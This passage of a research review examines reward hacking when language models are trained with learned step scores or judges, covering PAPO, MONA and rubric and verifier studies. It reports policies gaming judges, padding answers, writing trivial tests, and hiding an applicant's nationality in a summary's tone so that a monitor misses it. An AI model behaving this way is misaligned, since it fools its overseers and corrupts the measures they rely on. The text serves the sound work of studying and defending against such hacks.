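Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, did the opposite of VeriGate and used the learned score only on right answers. Their scorer is a language model that reads the whole solution alongside a reference solution and gives it 0, 0.5 or 1 for the quality of its reasoning. It isn't a PRM in the sense used so far, because it gives one score per answer rather than one per step.

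PAPO computes two advantages for each answer and adds them. The outcome advantage is the usual GRPO one. The process advantage compares a right answer's quality score with those of the other right answers in the group, and is zero for wrong answers.

The group of four from the tank problem has one sound answer, one digit-canceller and two wrong answers, with outcome advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the judge gives the sound answer 1 and the digit-canceller 0, their process advantages are +1 and −1, and the four totals are +2, 0, −1 and −1. Training no longer reinforces the cancelling, and no score from the judge can raise a wrong answer's total.

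When Tan and colleagues used the judge's score as the whole reward, Qwen2.5-7B reached 44.0% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, by update 300. Its answers then grew longer and longer, and its accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% between updates 600 and 700. On one number theory problem they examined, all three sampled answers began with genuine work, then drifted into the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and solved it neatly. The policy had apparently memorised a piece of mathematics that the judge would approve, and used it when the real problem was too hard.

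The same model reached 51.3% with PAPO, compared with a best of 46.3% with the checked outcome alone. PAPO scored higher in 28 of 30 comparisons across five models and six benchmarks.

Their control experiments are more informative than the main result. These experiments replaced the judge's score with other numbers and kept everything else the same. The table shows percent accuracy on OlympiadBench.

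| Score used to rank the right answers | Best during training | After 1,090 updates |
|---|---|---|
| None (checked outcome only) | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| Judge's quality score | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| Random choice of 0, 0.5 or 1 | 42.4 | 37.4 |
| Length of the answer | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| Length, but ranking all answers | 43.1 | 1.7 |

The length runs are a stress test because a policy can always write more. When length also counted for wrong answers, the policy collapsed. When it counted only among right answers, the policy ended 2.5 points below the checked-outcome run. So even a completely gameable score did limited damage when wrong answers couldn't benefit from it. These are single runs, but the gap between 40.5 and 1.7 is too wide to be noise.

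The policy can still game the reward among answers marked right, by learning to write whatever the judge scores highly. The checker's false positives also still count as right. PAPO's answers grew to about 4,600 tokens. On problems that both policies solved, 47.7% of PAPO's answers contained an explicit check of the result, compared with 22.7% for the policy trained on the checker alone. The extra checking could reflect better reasoning or just a habit that the judge rewards.

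Tan and colleagues compared the judge with three human annotators. It agreed with the majority of them on 94.6% of correct answers, and about equally often on short and long ones. But those answers came from the model before training, so the test doesn't show whether the judge stayed accurate on text from a policy that had trained against it for a thousand updates.

### Letting the step reward fade

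Another way to limit gaming is to use the step reward early and then remove it. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested this on an agent that edits film trailers. The agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, inspects video clips with software tools and then submits an edit. Its four kinds of task are choosing shots, putting them in order, setting the cut points, and adding sound and transitions. After training on outcomes alone, the agent averaged more than 60 turns on the last kind, called Fine Cut.

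A language model scored each turn, and the advantage of turn t was

outcome advantage + λ × process advantage of turn t

where the process advantage compares the turn with the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task. In one run, λ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another, it was 0.5 until update 20 and then fell to zero by update 30. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Fine Cut | All tasks |
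|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Outcome plus step reward, fixed weight | 0.239 | lower than outcome only on the three other task types |
| Outcome plus step reward, fading weight | 0.293 | 0.447 |

With the fixed weight, the step reward kept rising while the outcome score and the share of completed tasks fell. The agent reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. Adding the two advantages makes this possible even though the outcome is always part of the reward. For example, a turn in a failed attempt might have an outcome advantage of −0.6 and a process advantage of +1.5. If the process advantage is weighted by λ = 0.5, the total is +0.15, so training reinforces the turn. PAPO prevents this by giving wrong answers no process advantage.

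When the step reward's weight was faded out, the agent still learned early on to use its tools and look at the footage. After update 30, only the outcome counted, so padding no longer raised the reward. But the developer has to choose when to begin the fade, and choosing well requires noticing when the outcome score stops following the step reward.

The largest gain, on Fine Cut, is also the least certain. The outcome score for that task comes entirely from a language-model judge, a different model from the one that scored the turns, so this is one learned reward added to another. A program computes the outcome for choosing and ordering shots. None of the step-scored runs beat outcome-only training on choosing shots, and the best gain on ordering them was 0.052. Zhao and colleagues evaluated each trained agent four times, which reduces the noise from testing but not from training.

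### Better credit, or problems the checker can't reach?

People give two reasons for adding step scores: they assign credit more precisely within an answer, and they provide a signal in silent groups. These methods use learned scores in different places, so they relate to the two reasons differently. Their models and benchmarks differ too much to rank the methods by gain.

| Method | Where the learned score acts | Gain over the checked outcome alone |
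|---|---|---|
| Clip and Delta | Every group | −0.4 to +0.9 points on MATH |
| PRIME | Mostly groups with right and wrong answers | 4.1 points, seven benchmarks |
| VeriGate, 1.5B policy | Groups with only wrong answers | 3.0 points, six benchmarks |
| PAPO, 7B policy | Groups with at least two right answers | 3.1 points, six benchmarks |

PRIME's gain is the best evidence that more precise credit helps. Cui and colleagues filter out problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy, which should remove most of the groups in which the checker gives no signal. Anything the policy learned from PRIME's token rewards therefore came largely from groups in which the checker already gave a signal.

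VeriGate tests the second reason almost in isolation, since its PRM acts only when the checker gives no signal. The PRM helped a little, and Agrawal and colleagues report that the share of problems without a right answer fell faster than with the checker alone. It kept the policy learning on the hard problems in their comparison, but the policy got only 1.6% of them right, no more than the policy that had gamed its PRM.

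Tan and colleagues attribute PAPO's advantage mainly to groups in which every answer is right, where the checker alone gives the policy nothing to learn from. With the checker alone, the share of answers that taught the 7B policy nothing rose from about 40% to 69% during training. With PAPO, it stayed near 44%. Their random scores also gave the policy something to learn from in these groups but made it worse, so having something to learn from isn't enough.

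A comparison in the PAPO paper suggests that groups where every answer is right aren't the main source of PAPO's gain either. The comparison method multiplies the checked outcome by the judge's score and uses the product as an ordinary GRPO reward. When every answer in a group is right, the outcome is always 1, so the product is just the judge's score and the advantages are the same as PAPO's. The two methods differ only in groups with both right and wrong answers. The product reached only 46.7% on OlympiadBench, about the same as the checker alone, while PAPO reached 51.3%. If that difference isn't noise, it comes from how PAPO treats mixed groups, where it ranks the right answers separately from rewarding correctness.

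The gains that hold up best seem to come from groups in which the checker already separates good answers from bad. Adding a learned score is also safest in these groups, because the checker's verdict can outweigh the score's mistakes.

### Whether larger policies game less

In the runs by Agrawal and colleagues, training on the PRM alone ruined the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and barely affected the 7-billion-parameter one. The two runs differed in much more than size, so they don't show that larger policies are less prone to gaming, though larger policies might be if they can earn reward honestly.

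The 7B run used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and keeps the original ones fixed. This may limit how much a policy can change. The run also allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512, used larger batches, and lasted 800 steps instead of 900. All three 7B policies ended within about 1.3 points of each other on GSM8K and MATH, so the training may have changed the model little regardless of the reward.

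Other 7B policies have collapsed. The one that Tan and colleagues trained on their judge's score fell to 2.4%, and PURE's PRM-only runs on 7B models also broke down. Both studies sampled far more answers per update than Agrawal and colleagues did in their 7B run. Tan and colleagues sampled 1,024 per update, or more than 600,000 before the collapse. Agrawal and colleagues sampled at most 128 per update, or about 100,000 in total, so their run might have failed with more training.

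Small policies don't always collapse, either. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the PRM with Math-Shepherd, which they describe as weaker, the PRM-only arm scored 36.2% on MATH instead of 14.2%, close to the 39.8% from the checker. The weaker PRM may have done less harm because its errors were harder for this policy to find. In another run, they trained the 1.5B policy only on the 2,969 MATH problems it still couldn't solve after ordinary GRPO. The PRM-only arm then scored 36.4% on the MATH benchmark, well above the 20.0% of the checker-only arm, which had almost nothing to learn from. The PRM-only policy still gamed the PRM, in that the PRM score rose while the checked reward stayed flat, but it kept most of its general ability.

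How badly a policy failed depended on the PRM, the training problems, the number of samples and the limits on the update. None of these experiments varied the policy's size while holding those factors fixed.

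## What should train models on tasks that no program can check?

Most methods that add step scores to an outcome reward rely on a checker to outweigh the learned step score when that score is wrong. Nobody can write a checker for a medical consultation, a legal argument or a research plan, so an outcome reward for these tasks has to come from a learned model, usually a language-model judge. The choice is then between a learned score for the steps and a learned score for the result.

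A judge of whole answers shares the PRM's main weakness, since a phrase that it overrates can earn reward on every problem. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that every reward compresses a complicated goal into a simple score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. On their account, the source of the reward matters less than the compression. That explains why both the judge and the PRM fail, but it doesn't help a designer choose between them. They still differ in which tricks a policy can learn and how easily an auditor can find those tricks.

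### Why supervise the steps

The best-known case for rewarding steps rather than outcomes is Stuhlmüller and Byun's *The spectrum* (Ought, 2022), also circulated as "Supervise Process, not Outcomes". They argue that the outcomes of the most important tasks arrive too late to train on, since the long-term effects of a vaccine or a government policy may take decades to appear. If training needs outcomes, AI will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as persuading people in short conversations. They also argue, as do Uesato and colleagues, that a model has no incentive to tamper with the measurement of a result that never earns it a reward.

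People already trust some work because of how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because it was made of well-understood modules and its deployment followed a well-understood plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun apply the same idea to the question of whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A careful reader would clarify the question, search for studies, check each study's population, design and risk of bias, discard those that fail, and summarise the rest. People can demonstrate or judge each step without learning whether the supplements helped.

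Judging a model's steps works only if each step makes sense on its own, and Stuhlmüller and Byun call breaking long tasks into such steps the fundamental problem. They also concede that training a whole system on one overall metric nearly always improves that metric, and that the parts soon lose their separate meanings. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way did much better than structured ones and replaced them.

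Their argument that supervising the process is safe by construction assumes that a person understands each step, but developers who use PRMs put a learned model in that person's place. The policy then gains nothing from corrupting the outcome measure, but it still gains from fooling the PRM.

### Approving a step without rewarding what follows

The idea now also goes by the name MONA, as *Thoughts on process based supervision* notes. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, MONA gives an action no credit for later rewards. Action a in situation s earns only

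r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and the approval is an overseer's estimate, made before seeing what happens next, of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The policy can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this on three tasks they built. Each task contains a *multi-step reward hack*, which requires at least two steps.

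| Task | What the policy should do | The multi-step hack |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | Write tests that cover the problem | Write correct but trivial tests, then trivial code |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text | Ignore nationality | Hide the nationality in the wording |
| Push one block into a hole watched by a camera | Push one block and finish | Block the camera, then push in both blocks |

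In the test-writing task, a language model scores the tests for correctness but not coverage. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 1, and the policy's code passes the thorough tests 50% of the time and the trivial ones 95% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.95 for trivial ones, so the policy learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits both with 1, so it doesn't push the policy towards either.

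Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on the two language tasks using ordinary training and MONA, with the same rewards for both. Under ordinary training, the policy's measured reward rose while its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced better code, though its measured reward was lower.

In the loan data, the applicant's nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the sign of their cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary policy scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor that penalised mentions of nationality. It described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary policy's accuracy fell sharply and the MONA policy's didn't change.

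The monitor does not appear to have taught the policy to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the policy for mentioning nationality, and the policy still hid it. They suspect that the model already avoided the subject before training. The hidden code came from rewarding the final decision, and the monitor did little to prevent it.

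These demonstrations use small tasks that the researchers designed to contain a hack. The language tasks have only two steps each, and the coding prompt told the model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. The camera task uses a toy grid with no language model.

### What the restriction costs

A policy trained with MONA loses some capability because it can't learn good steps that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never have taught AlphaGo that move.

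Suppose an overseer expects a standard method to work 60% of the time and an unfamiliar one 40% of the time, but their measured success rates when tried would be 60% and 90%. Ordinary training switches to the unfamiliar method. MONA keeps the standard one because it trains on the overseer's expectations, so its measured success rate is 30 points lower. The policy missed a discovery if the unfamiliar method solved the problem, but avoided a hack if that method fooled the final judge. On a task that no program can check, a designer can't tell which happened from the scores alone.

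Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think monitoring can still catch most reward hacks. They developed it for systems whose strategies people can't follow.

The approval also has to be based on a prediction of how good a step is, not on the observed result. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the result to compute the approval. The policy learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, the frozen model responded to the tone, and the hack returned.

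PRMs trained on sampled continuations can't give MONA's protection, because their labels depend on what happens after the step. A PRM trained on human labels like those in PRM800K could, provided each step is rewarded only with its own score. PURE's minimum rule doesn't meet that condition.

### Why step scores may not be enough

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't stop a hack that fits within one step. In the test-writing task, the policy can still write code that recognises each test case and returns the stored answer. Their analysis also shows that a policy trained with MONA gains from making its overseer overrate an action. The safe opening sentence that earned a perfect score from the Qwen PRM is a hack of this kind, and MONA would have rewarded it too.

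Choosing the size of a step is also difficult. A long step can contain a complete hack, while a very short one may be impossible to judge. An overseer can check whether a line in a derivation follows from the previous ones, but the value of a question to a patient in a medical consultation depends on what the answer could reveal, so the overseer has to predict the rest of the consultation. DeepSeek gave the difficulty of defining a step as its first reason for abandoning PRMs.

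Some fields outside mathematics have well-defined steps. Reviewers of medical studies follow written guidelines, which is why Pronesti and colleagues could check risk-of-bias assessments with a program. Literature reviews have similar conventions. The steps for working out why an experiment failed are much harder to write down, and a PRM for that task would probably learn what competent work usually looks like.

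### How learned scores for whole answers hold up

For open-ended answers, many developers use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language-model judge marks as met or not met. A rubric is more specific than asking the judge whether an answer is good, but policies still learn to exploit it, according to a study by Mahmoud and colleagues described by Gupta and Joshi. The study compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models. On medical rubrics, the weak judge's false-positive rate was 10.3% and its false-negative rate 6.8%. On science rubrics, the two rates were 19.8% and 4.4%.

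The errors were not random, because the policy changed what it wrote during training. Among the medical criteria that it newly earned, the share that the panel judged unmet grew from 39% to 65%, so by the end about two-thirds of the apparent improvement was false credit. Random errors would only have made training a little slower, since the medical figures give a J of about 0.83 (J is one minus the sum of the two error rates).

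This trend did not appear with a strong judge, but the rubric was still a problem. Judges who compared answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. So the policy really did meet more of the criteria, but its answers got worse. A better judge can't fix this, because the criteria leave out part of what makes an answer good. How the rubric is written also matters. In another study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a policy trained on rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 35.9 for a policy trained on rubrics written with one.

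How quickly a policy exploits a judge depends on how easily it finds the flaw. One group planted eight biases in its judges, and policies exploited six after between 68 and 478 training steps but never exploited the other two. An auditing agent that couldn't see the judge's scores flagged all six hacked runs, which is encouraging, although the researchers had planted the flaws themselves.

An evaluation may have the same flaws as the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies hacked judges of every size that scored without reasoning first. When the judges did reason, the policy instead learned to fool the stronger judge that the researchers used as the gold reward, which partly explains why it won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing test. Without an answer key, a rising gold reward doesn't prove that the policy has improved.

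### When the answer overwhelms the judge

Agents have also learned to exploit judges that check only a small part of a task. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, built at Meta, in which an agent uses simulated phone apps to do things like schedule meetings or send messages. The verifier compares each action that changes something with an expected action, using exact matching for fields such as an email's identifier and a language-model judge only for free text such as a message.

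On 450 hand-labelled attempts, the verifier's precision was 0.99. A language-model judge on its own had a precision of 0.53, so nearly half of the attempts it accepted were failures.

When the researchers used an early version of this verifier as a training reward, the agent still learned to exploit it. In search tasks, the only action to check is the final message to the user, so the reward depends almost entirely on the judge. The agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the judge and produced false positives. In one example, it said it had counted the events for each contact but wrote template code where the name should have been. The researchers stopped this exploit by adding a general check on the style of the message.

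Froger and colleagues don't report how often the exploit occurred or how long training continued after the repair. But the exploit appeared where the verifier had no rule to apply.

### Wrong answers that are harder to spot

A judge may become less useful as the policy improves, even if the policy doesn't trick it. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models judged each other's answers without seeing the correct ones. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

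If the verifier accepts 95% of right answers from both models, J falls from 0.63 to 0.12. According to the theory of random errors, this makes the learning signal about a fifth as strong. The verifier is also more likely to accept wrong answers that look well argued.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models contradict themselves, which a reader notices. Strong models may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake. The verifiers also tended to work out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems they often got it wrong. On one set of hard problems, 39.1% of the verifiers' rejections of right answers involved such a mistake.

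The two figures come from different models, and nobody trained a policy in this study, so it doesn't show that a verifier gets worse as a single policy learns. The verifier and the stronger generator are also both Qwen models and may share habits, although the general pattern held for nearly every verifier and in three subject areas. A larger judge may not solve this. On hard mathematics problems, the verifiers' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and on wrong answers) levelled off at about 0.65, however well they could solve problems themselves.

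This affects process reward models (PRMs) too. Wrong steps that follow from an earlier mistake are hard to catch one at a time, because each step looks valid given the previous one.

### Creating a checker

Sometimes a designer can make an uncheckable task partly checkable. In mathematics, the policy can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel verifies every line, so persuasive wording cannot get an invalid step accepted.

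The kernel only checks that the proof proves the formal statement. Someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the translation is sometimes wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that are vacuously true and others that cannot be proved. For example, if a translator turns the hypothesis "n is greater than 2" into "n is less than 0" for natural numbers, no such n exists, so any conclusion follows and a one-line proof passes.

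An imperfect translation can still be good enough for training. One method in the survey takes a vote among a model's sampled answers, then tries to confirm the winner in Lean. The step that translates answers into formal statements and proves them had a precision of only 84.5%. Yet training with this reward scored 35.40 on average across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 with the true answers. This suggests the policy could not easily learn to trigger the mistakes. However, those problems all had known answers, so the researchers could measure how well the method worked.

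Most proofs are in ordinary language, and translating long ones into a form a program can check takes a lot of work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learns to write and grade ordinary-language proofs. DeepSeek trained a language model as a proof verifier, then rewarded the proof writer for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it. A further check, called meta-verification, tests whether the problems the verifier reports are real. Writing and grading improve in turns, and the team uses more computing power on verification to label harder proofs without human help.

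DeepSeek reports strong results on competition mathematics, so the approach can teach a model something. Meta-verification catches false negatives, where the verifier invents a flaw. But it has nothing to examine when the verifier misses a real flaw, and a policy exploits these false positives. Running the verifier many times also helps little if its runs miss the same flaws.

PRIME, Cui and colleagues' method, retrains its scorer on a checker's verdicts, so the scorer eventually learns to give new tricks low scores. But here the new labels come from the same kind of model as the old ones. Having people or Lean examine some of the proofs the verifier accepts would again provide an independent check. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study of answer-based training, obtaining true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully.

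### What a stress test can certify

A developer who has to rely on a PRM can attack it before training begins. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) edits correct solutions to GSM8K problems to make the answers wrong, and counts an edit as an exploit if the PRM's score rises anyway. It uses five kinds of edit, such as adding confident verification steps or repeating the wrong answer, each at five strengths. The search keeps the worst exploit for each of the 25 combinations, so the results cover different kinds and strengths of edit.

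Shihab and Afrin tested the Qwen PRM from Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. When they averaged its step scores, they found 44 exploits, the worst of which raised the score by 0.294. Only one exploit remained when they used the minimum step score instead, which doesn't reward padding.

Fine-tuning the process reward model (PRM) on the exploits it had fallen for reduced the exploit rate from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the worst increase from 0.333 to about 0.2, but a new search still found exploits. The improvement came from training on attacks, and using a diverse set of them made no clear difference.

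Shihab and Afrin prove that repairing 96% of the combinations doesn't necessarily make a PRM 96% safe, because the one combination left unrepaired may be the worst. They illustrate this with an artificial grid of 576 combinations whose severities, on a scale from 0 to 1, they know exactly.

| Share of combinations repaired | Worst flaw remaining |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
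| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

What the coverage figure does limit is the average. If the repaired share is ρ, the worst flaw in the repaired part is ε, and the worst elsewhere is U, the average severity is at most

ρε + (1 − ρ)U

(assuming the repair made no unrepaired flaw worse). At 96%, that is about 0.04, even though a flaw of 0.62 remains. The low figure is little reassurance for training, which can reinforce the one remaining flaw.

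Bounding the worst case requires further assumptions. If every tested attack has severity at most ε, every possible attack lies within a distance r of a tested one, and severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, then no attack can have severity above ε + L·r. Nobody knows L or r for ordinary-language text, and Shihab and Afrin say their 25 combinations don't come close to covering it.

The test also works by editing correct solutions, whereas a policy can write anything. The Qwen PRM passed this test almost perfectly with the minimum rule, yet Tiwari and colleagues' policy had gamed the same PRM under the same rule with its one empty sentence. The stress test couldn't have found this because none of its edits turned a solution into an empty opening. As with fuzzing and the selection-error audit, a developer should therefore treat a failure as a reason to reject a PRM, but shouldn't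 assume that a PRM that passes is safe to train on for long.

### A mathematical proof

If the proof is in Lean, a program can check everything except whether the problem was translated faithfully, so the translation is the part a model is most likely to game. The risk becomes serious if the same policy writes both the translation and the proof, because an easier statement earns it more reward later. This is a form of the test-writing hack, and the same remedy should work. The designer can reward the translation only for its faithfulness, judged before any proof is attempted, and give it no credit for a successful proof.

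A useful way to audit a formal statement is to try to prove something false from its assumptions. If the attempt succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other and the statement is worthless. Another is to have someone who hasn't seen the original problem translate the formal statement back into ordinary language, then compare the translation with the original.

When a learned verifier grades proofs in ordinary language, the danger is that it will accept a coherent argument that rests on one early mistake. Audits of the verifier should use proofs by the current policy, since a verifier that catches a weak model's mistakes may miss a strong model's. An auditor could insert a single error into some of the policy's sound proofs and count how many the verifier still accepts. Formalising a few accepted proofs at regular intervals would test the verifier without relying on another learned judge.

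### A medical answer

Suppose a patient with low iron asks which supplement to take and for how long. A program can check whether the dose is within a guideline's range, whether the supplement interacts with the patient's listed medicines, and whether the cited guideline exists. It can't check whether the advice suits this patient, and the outcome may take months to appear.

If a rubric supplies the reward, the policy will probably first exploit how the judge marks individual criteria. An answer can earn credit by briefly mentioning pregnancy, stomach ulcers, diet and a follow-up test, even if the patient can no longer find the instruction that matters. Adding up credit across criteria rewards padding, much as summing step scores does. The programmed checks of dose and interactions should therefore be able to reject an answer whatever its rubric score.

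The audit should focus on the criteria that the policy has gained since training began. Suppose it met 50 of 100 criteria before training and the judge now credits it with 60. If 65% of the ten new credits are wrong, a clinician who checks all 60 will find that about 11% are wrong because of training, which looks like ordinary judging error, whereas checking only the new ten would show that most of the improvement isn't real. Clinicians should also compare the policy's answers with those of the untrained model without seeing the rubric, since that comparison exposed the faulty criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

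### A long research task

Suppose an agent has two weeks to review whether iron supplements reduce fatigue. A program can check that the cited studies exist, that the numbers in the agent's tables match those in the studies, and that the combined estimate follows from the tables. It can't check whether the agent chose sensible rules for including studies or missed an important study.

If a judge scores only the final report, the agent has an incentive to make the report look thorough and to make early choices that help the later work score well. In a literature review, for example, narrow inclusion rules leave a few tidy studies that agree with each other, so the report reads as clear and confident. With ordinary training, a high final score reinforces the choice of narrow rules. Human reviewers often publish their rules before they collect any studies, and a designer can use the same order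 in training. An overseer approves the rules before the agent has seen any results, and the final score does not add to the reward for choosing them.

A reader of the finished report can't detect this hack, because the excluded studies aren't in it. To find them, an auditor has to repeat the search with broader rules on a sample of reviews and check whether the conclusion changes. The loan experiment suggests another test. The auditor changes a study's sponsor or some other detail that shouldn't matter, or reverses the direction of its result, and checks whether the agent's rating of the study's quality changes.

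The evidence is weakest for long tasks. Gupta and Joshi found audits of verifiers for long agent tasks but no studies of training with them, and Froger and colleagues describe the overwhelmed judge without giving rates. The language-model experiments with MONA had two steps, while a two-week review might have thousands. Over that many steps, an overseer who approves a harmful step once in a thousand may approve several, whereas being too strict at the same rate would hinder the agent little.
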